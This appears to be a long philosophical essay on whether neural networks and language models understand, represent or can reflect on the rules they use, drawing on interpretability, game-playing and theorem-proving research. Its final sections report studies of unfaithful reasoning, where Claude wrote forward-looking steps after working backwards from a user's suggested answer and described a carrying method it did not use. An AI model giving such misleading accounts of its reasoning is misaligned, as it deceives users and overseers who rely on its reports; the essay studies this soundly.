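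Liu and colleagues say that the network with two positions has discovered Newton's force. But the same equation gives the bend as next position − 2 × present position + previous position. A network that predicts the next position well, and still has the present and previous positions among its activations, will therefore contain the direction and strength of the force almost automatically. Liu and colleagues list their reliance on linear probes as a limitation. Nobody can tell whether the network uses the force without changing it inside the network and checking whether the predicted orbit bends more or less.

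The other reply, from Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), is that the further training used in the test can destroy what it is supposed to reveal. Using linear probes on unaltered networks, they found physical quantities, including the inverse-square force, with correlations above 0.90 on systems unlike those in training. After further training, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. When they repeated the orbit experiment, further training made the network discard speed and distance and rely on constants such as mass. This would explain why three of the five formulas that Vafa and colleagues found contain only masses.

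The 2025 result still shows that the network couldn't readily apply information about force to a new task, but it therefore no longer shows that the network lacked that information. The failure is a real limitation even if the training method contributed to it. Internò and colleagues also rely on reading activations, so their finding could be another case like the pendulum's energy.

### Three tiers and a motley mix

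Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to distinguish three tiers of understanding in LLMs: of concepts, of states of the world, and of principles.

At the lowest tier, a model has one internal state for something, however it comes up. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in pictures and in descriptions that didn't name it. When they raised the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the answer was "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

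At the second tier, a model connects such concepts into facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco, or keeps track of a changing situation, as the Othello network does. At the third, it replaces a collection of facts with a procedure that produces them all. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the addition network. They think these tiers deserve the name "understanding" because they take understanding to consist in grasping connections. Their case is good on that definition, but the definition leaves out Whewell's further requirement that somebody be able to think about the connections.

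They also stress that the higher tiers don't replace simpler methods. A single model contains what they call a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which work side by side with little central control. For example, researchers including Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each apply to some sums. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one part estimates the sum at about 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and a third computes that its last two digits are 95.

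The first two parts would be enough here. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five picks out the right one. An estimate off by six would give an answer off by ten. Together the two parts produce the sum, though neither adds the numbers, much as Darwin's bees produce hexagons through habits that don't involve hexagons. The method is more than memory, since it works on sums the model has never seen, but a right answer doesn't show that the model represents addition as a single operation.

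In 2025 Kim and colleagues found part of a language model that handles syllogisms by their form alone. Other parts respond to whether the statements are believable, and can override it. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if one of its premises is unbelievable, such as "all vegetation is an institution".

The same year, Merullo and colleagues found a rough way to separate the weights a model uses for memorising from those it uses for reasoning. They distinguished weights that matter on average across many inputs from weights that matter only in a few cases. Removing the second kind suppressed word-for-word recitation and recall of facts but left logical reasoning largely intact.

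### Can training make an internal state wrong?

Changing an activation can show that a network uses it, but to count as a representation, the activation must also be capable of being wrong. Philosophers often illustrate this problem with the example of a frog whose brain responds to passing flies and sometimes to bees. If the response stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "fly or bee", and the frog is never mistaken. A common solution is to say that the response has a *function*. Frogs have it because it helped their ancestors catch flies, so it is supposed to occur when there is a fly, and is wrong when a bee causes it.

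Training may do the same for a network. It strengthens the weights that lead to better outputs, so a trained network's internal states exist partly because they helped to produce those outputs. A state in the Othello network that tracks a disc of one colour on D6 helped to produce legal moves, so the state would be wrong if the disc were the other colour. Training would then supply the standard of correctness that Hurley found missing in the thermostat.

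The philosopher Patrick Butlin objected in 2021 that predicting text seems to be the wrong kind of task to give a model's internal states functions that concern the world. The task rewards a model for producing the word "Paris" in the right place, whatever is true of the city. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière answer that later training can give states such functions, because people judge the model's answers partly by whether they are true. This reply depends on how accurately people judge. If they approve of a plausible falsehood, training favours the state that produced it, and that state's function may be to match what people accept.

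The Othello results raise a more specific difficulty, because many different boards allow the same legal moves. Training a network to predict legal moves rewards it equally for tracking the board and for tracking only what affects the next move. Where the two differ, training doesn't settle which one the network's internal state is supposed to track. The network's connection to an actual board also depends on people, who decide which symbol stands for which square. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts this convention among the principles that link the network to the game.

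One might also object to this view's appeal to history. If the same weights had come together by accident, the network would work exactly the same way, yet on this view none of its states could be wrong about anything. A defender can accept this and say that the history explains only what counts as a mistake, not how the network works. That seems reasonable, though it means that nobody can tell whether a state is a representation just by examining the network. The argument from training gives a clear enough standard of error for a state about the colour of a disc that decides whether a move is legal. The standard for a language model's states about Paris depends on how people trained the model and what they rewarded.

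### More than conformity

Researchers can tell whether information they find inside a network guides its behaviour by changing that information and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

| Network | What researchers found inside | What happened when they changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | Positions on five circles | Removing any circle increased the error |
| Othello | The board, as "mine" and "yours" | The network predicted moves that fitted the altered board |
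| Claude 3 Sonnet | A pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge | The model described itself as the bridge |
| Pendulum | Energy, with an R² of 1.00 | The prediction of the next state stayed the same |
| Orbits, from two positions | Force, with an R² of about 0.999 | Liu and colleagues report no such test |

The first three do more than conform to a rule. The addition network comes closest to tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, since the same few circles produce all the answers. The Othello network has a state that stands for something outside it, changes as the game changes and guides what the network does. That is enough for practical possession of some relations between squares, even if narrow rules keep the state up to date. The heuristics that LLMs use for ordinary sums do guide them, but those rules are narrower than addition, and the models only conform to addition itself.

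None of these findings shows contemplation. The researchers changed a state inside each network and watched it do its usual task, which could show only whether the state guides that task. Vafa and colleagues went further and tested whether their networks could use the board or the force in a new task, and the networks did badly. Even success would have shown only a more flexible skill, like that of the rat that stops working for spoiled food. The addition network has no way to think about the circles it uses, and the Othello network can't consider a position that nobody has reached. A language model can at least answer questions about how it adds, but what one Claude model says doesn't match what researchers found inside it.

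## Can a machine think about the rules and relations it uses?

Whewell's lamb can't explain how it keeps its balance, but a language model can give an answer when asked how it added two numbers. Insight, in Whewell's sense, involves acting on a relation one has in mind, thinking about it apart from the act, and drawing further truths from it. The value of the model's answer as evidence depends on which of these abilities is in question. Researchers have looked for each of them in machines and found that a machine can have one without the others.

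### Trying moves before playing them

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, Halina (2021) asked whether AlphaGo is insightful by the standards psychologists apply to crows and chimpanzees. Psychologists usually look for evidence that the animal tries out actions in its head and has general knowledge, for example that wire bends, which it can use in new situations. Halina argues that AlphaGo does try out actions but lacks the general knowledge.

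In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 moves to choose from each turn, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so no program can examine them all. One of AlphaGo's neural networks picks out promising moves. It learned first from 28.4 million positions in games between strong human players, then by playing against earlier versions of itself. Another network estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win. Before each move, AlphaGo uses both networks to simulate many possible continuations of the game.

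To decide which move to explore next, it gives each one a score, roughly

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *Q* is how well the move has done in imaginary games so far, *P* is the probability that the first network gives it, *N* is the number of imaginary games played, and *n* is how many of them began with this move. The constant *c* sets how strongly the program favours moves it has rarely tried. Suppose *c* is 1 and AlphaGo has played 100 imaginary games:

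| Move | *P* | *n* | *Q* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.60 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Unusual | 0.05 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The network gives the usual move a much higher probability, but the next imaginary game will begin with the unusual one. If that move keeps doing well, AlphaGo explores it more. It then plays whichever move it has explored most. Its 37th move in the second game against Lee astonished the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated about a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it.

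AlphaGo therefore considers relations before it acts, at least relations between stones. It can explore a move and reject it because of what would follow, as the rat does when it works out what pressing a lever is now worth, though AlphaGo looks many steps ahead. But much of its skill doesn't depend on looking ahead, and is more like that of an expert who sees the right move at once. Playing on its own, the network that suggests moves won 85 per cent of its games against a strong amateur program.

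Halina's evidence that AlphaGo lacks this knowledge is that it can't play even slight variants of Go. Human players can usually adapt to variants such as Tibetan Go, in which a player who occupies all four corner points scores extra. The comparison is a little unfair, because a person who hadn't heard about the extra points would make mistakes too, and AlphaGo has no input through which anyone could tell it about them. Still, the limitation that would have mattered to Whewell is that AlphaGo can't consider any rule of Go as a rule, even though it applies the rules in every imaginary game.

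Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, remarks that no one can look at the numbers in a chess network and explain what insight it uses to win. AlphaGo can't explain its own play either. But an explicit rule can be a handicap. Go players used to learn the proverb that "the second line is the route to defeat", yet AlphaGo found a good sequence of moves along it. A rule also handicapped the six-year-olds who insisted that every block balances at its middle.

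### A rhyme chosen in advance

An LLM produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used rhymes to test whether a model plans beyond the next word. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found that patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", were already present at the end of the first line. When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green" but didn't rhyme. Over 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases.

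The words in the middle of the line are the best evidence of planning. If Claude had chosen "green" only at the end of the line, it would have had to attach the word to a sentence about hunger and rabbits. Claude wrote a different sentence, so "green" had influenced the words before it.

Not every model plans far ahead. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen looked for planning in Qwen-3, a family of smaller models. They counted a representation inside the model as a plan only if it caused a later word and shaped the text leading up to that word. The models often selected a rhyme early but seldom shaped the text far in advance to fit it. In simpler cases the larger models planned, for example by writing "an" because the next word would be "accountant".

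Claude's plan was also very small. The model represented the word "rabbit", and that representation guided what it wrote, but neither experiment shows that it was thinking about what makes two words rhyme.

### Carrying the one

Claude adds 36 and 59 through parallel pathways that combine an estimate of the sum with its last digit. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, as many people learn to do at school. The researchers found no sign of this method in the pathways that produced the answer.

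They suggest that the model learned to do sums and to explain them separately. Its training text contains many explanations of addition by people who carry the one. But none of those people described the model's own pathways, which developed because they helped it predict numbers. So Claude can think about a rule of addition, in the sense that it can state the rule and explain why it works, but this isn't the rule that produced its answer. (People's reports of why they acted can go wrong in the same way, as the shoppers' did with their stockings.)

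The model also uses these pathways for tasks that aren't presented as sums. The part that handles adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was active when the model was working out the year of an academic article from the journal's volume number, though nothing in the text indicated that this required addition. The model can therefore use what it has learned about 6 and 9 quite flexibly, but still can't report it. In Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's terms, the knowledge is in the system but not yet available to it.

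### Rules that no text described

Claude could have copied its explanation from people, so a better test uses a rule that nobody has written down for the model. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues devised several such tests in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples of a function's inputs and outputs, giving the function a meaningless name and no definition. For instance, a model might learn that the function turns 4 into 14 and 10 into 32. They then asked the model to define the function, with no examples in the prompt. It could sometimes write the equivalent of 3*x* + 2, and could also work out a function's input from its output.

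In another task, the training data gave only the distances between an unnamed city and well-known ones. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer questions about what people eat there. These results were well above chance but unreliable, particularly with the smaller model and more complicated functions.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models could describe their own habits. They trained GPT-4o to prefer gambles to safe choices, using examples that never mentioned risk. When asked to describe its attitude in one word, the model tended to answer "bold", while one trained on the safe choices answered "cautious". Models trained to write insecure code rated their own code as less secure.

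Later in 2025, Atticus Wang and colleagues found a simpler explanation for many such results, one that does not require the models to have observed their own behaviour. The extra training had roughly the effect of adding one fixed pattern to the model's activations, which pushed the model towards a general concept. A push towards boldness would make a model choose both gambles and the word "bold". Similarly, a man who has had three drinks may take more chances and call himself daring without keeping count of them.

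Under this explanation, the models don't observe themselves, but they can still use a relation learned in one task to do another, such as defining the function or naming the city. Whewell's instinct lacks this ability. Stich's speaker, who adds the right sound to every plural, can't do this with her rule, and Claude can't do it with its pathways for 36 + 59. So a model that has learned a rule from examples can't necessarily state it.

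### Noticing a planted concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested more directly whether models can detect what is going on inside them. He recorded the activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. For capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting.

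With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. It reported no injected thought in 100 trials where there was none, so it wasn't just agreeing with the question. In the successful trials, it reported the concept before the concept had affected anything it wrote. It therefore couldn't have worked out that something was wrong by reading its own text, as a model could after writing three sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge.

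A success rate of one in five under the best settings is poor for an ability to examine one's own thoughts. In 2026 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment with large open models and distinguished detecting a change inside a model from identifying its content. The models could often detect that something unusual had happened but were bad at identifying what it was. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as apples.

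Even a perfect score would show only that a model can detect which concept is active. To report how it added 36 and 59, it would have to detect how several parts of the calculation were related, which these experiments don't test.

### Theorems that nobody had proved

Whewell denied that dogs really have an idea of distance, partly because they never arrive at theorems about it. In the autumn of 2026, machines proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

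*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes some of the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It has consequences for many practical problems, such as dividing guests between two rooms so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are apart. A fast method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best arrangement does. The theorem implies that no fast method can guarantee even slightly more, unless every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

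The proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Nesterov, crediting the mathematician David Hilbert, defines a formal proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, *A* and "if *A* then *B*". Lean can check every step without understanding the subject. It doesn't get stuck as Achilles did with the Tortoise, because it has a rule of inference.

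Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports another example from 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP is not equal to VNP. The theorem is about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* below, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. They look almost the same, but the determinant of a large table can be calculated quickly. According to the theorem, no quick combination of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

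A proof of this has to cover infinitely many combinations, so a machine couldn't have produced it by trying each one. Unlike the network that adds on a circle, these systems wrote out general statements about addition and multiplication and derived a long chain of further truths from them. If proving theorems shows that someone has an idea, these systems have passed Whewell's test.

### Does a system that proves a theorem understand it?

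When mathematicians complain that the new proofs bring no understanding, they usually mean that people don't understand them. That may be true whether or not the machine does. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how prime numbers are distributed, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves". One could also ask whether the machine can do this.

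In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a mechanical procedure can check, from an intelligible one, which lets people see what makes the theorem true. Until recently, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without grasping some of the ideas behind it, so a proof was good evidence of understanding. De Toffoli and Duede use the same history in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* to support the view that mathematicians need to rethink what they want from a proof. A machine with far more time and memory than a person might complete a logical proof without grasping the ideas behind it.

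The system can't have found the proof by blind search, because possible sequences of steps multiply much as the conversations on Block's list do. Something in the system must pick out steps likely to lead to a proof. It might be a grasp of the whole argument, like an architect's plan, or a large collection of narrow habits, like those bees use to build a honeycomb, and the finished proof would look the same in either case.

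The way the systems choose and use their ideas is better evidence. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), published on *Proofs and Prompts*, a website where mathematicians discuss AI, collects their first responses to the October release. In it, Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometrical object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model had used the trick, along with two papers that build on it, to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative. The trick came from people, but no one had told the model that it would work there. By contrast, chimpanzees such as Sheba can use a relation in one setting and fail to use it in another that differs only slightly.

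The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, had a more mixed reaction. She told Aaronson that the proof introduces a completely new and bizarre code, and that the paper is so badly written that nobody could read it without AI. When she asked Astra, one of OpenAI's models, for a sensible statement of what one part of the construction achieves, it put one together from claims scattered throughout the paper. Astra could therefore do at least a little of the explaining and distilling that Aaronson asks of mathematicians.

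Bad writing might still be a sign of poor understanding, since someone who understands an argument generally knows which part matters most. Just before the October release, Idrissi (2026) complained in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that models spend several paragraphs on elementary details and hide the key point in a turn of phrase. In his own use of them, he had seen little sign that they could build up a theory or decide which results should organise a paper. However, plenty of good mathematicians write badly, and a system can solve a problem without having been trained to explain the solution well.

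A proof also doesn't have to be short enough for one person to understand in full. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that what counts as mathematical understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups took decades and thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. If the mathematicians who proved it understood it, they did so collectively, each knowing only part, so it would be unreasonable to require a machine to grasp a whole proof at once.

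Another way to test understanding comes from programming. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, recalls studying what it means to understand a program by recording what programmers said aloud during maintenance work. To change one part of a program safely, a programmer must know how the other parts depend on it. One could similarly ask a system which steps of its proof would fail without a given assumption, or have it use the new code from the Unique Games proof on a different problem. A system that did this reliably could reason about the proof as well as produce it.

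The October results don't show whether a machine thinks about mathematics when it has no problem to solve. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, so people had already decided which questions were worth asking. In the reactions collected by Proofs and Prompts, Nicholas Williams objects that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. The chimpanzee compared clues to get food, and the model proved theorems because somebody asked it to. But students also prove what their teachers set them, and we don't usually take that alone as a sign that they lack understanding.

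Whewell would have wanted insight into the axioms as well as a valid chain of steps. He held that a person with a clear idea of space sees that two straight lines can't enclose an area, and can't conceive of them doing so. Lean accepts its axioms without any such insight. The systems that write the proofs may have it, but it's hard to think of how it would change their behaviour.

### Definitions without use

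A model may also be able to state a rule that it can't use. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), named after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great. They asked seven LLMs to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to recognise examples, produce their own and edit others.

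In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to fill in a missing word in an ABAB poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme. When asked about the word, it said that it didn't rhyme.

The models defined concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. Even when they did, their failure rates were 55 per cent for recognising examples and 40 per cent each for producing and editing them. Mancoridis and colleagues scaled the 55 per cent figure so that guessing would give a failure rate of 100 per cent. The models actually gave the wrong answer about 28 per cent of the time, which is still a lot for concepts they had just defined correctly.

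Ryle's bad chess player, who memorises every maxim and still loses, has the same trouble. Teachers test definitions in exams because a student who can define a sonnet can generally recognise one. The link between defining a concept and using it seems to have been weaker in these models, so a good definition from them was weaker evidence of understanding than one from a student.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the proofs of autumn 2026 show that this gap isn't a general feature of LLMs. If a proof misapplies a definition, Lean rejects the step. A system that has written millions of lines that Lean accepts can both state its definitions and use them. Mathematics may be a favourable case, though, because a program can catch each mistake as the system makes it. No such program checks whether a line of verse is ironic, so success with theorems doesn't guarantee that current models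 have closed the gap in literature or psychology.

### Is written reasoning the thinking or a record of it?

Many LLMs now write a long series of steps before they answer a hard question. These steps might be the model's thoughts, a record of thinking that happens elsewhere, or an account that has little to do with how the model got its answer.

The steps an LLM writes can affect its answer, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. It can therefore use a result it has written down without working it out again, as a person does with pencil and paper. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model relies on its steps by cutting its reasoning short or putting mistakes into it. The final answer often changed on some tasks, but on others it mostly stayed the same, so the model can't have depended much on the steps there.

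Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from an answer but wrote its steps as if it had worked forwards. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round the result down, and told it that the user had worked this out by hand and got 4. Claude couldn't calculate this cosine itself, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times 0.8 was 4. When the researchers looked inside the model, they found that it had got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by five.

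Published proofs usually leave out the false starts, so their readers have the opposite problem. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI supplied prompts and short summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its 372 results. OpenAI calls the summaries "reasoning traces", but Leech and colleagues reject that name. For the other results, mathematicians can follow each step and still not know how the system came up with it.

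Writing can still be part of contemplation. A geometer who draws a diagram and then notices that two angles are equal has done some of her thinking on paper. An LLM that writes down a lemma, finds a counterexample and changes the lemma is using its text in much the same way, provided that the counterexample caused the change.

The same explanation can be false in one case and true in another. When Claude answers 36 + 59 with 95 straight away and then explains that it carried the 1, it describes a method it didn't use. If it instead writes that 6 + 9 is 15 and that it carries the 1 before giving the sum, it can use the carried 1 to work out the answer. An experimenter could test whether it does by changing the written 15 to 16. If the answer became 96, Claude would be using the written steps to get the sum.
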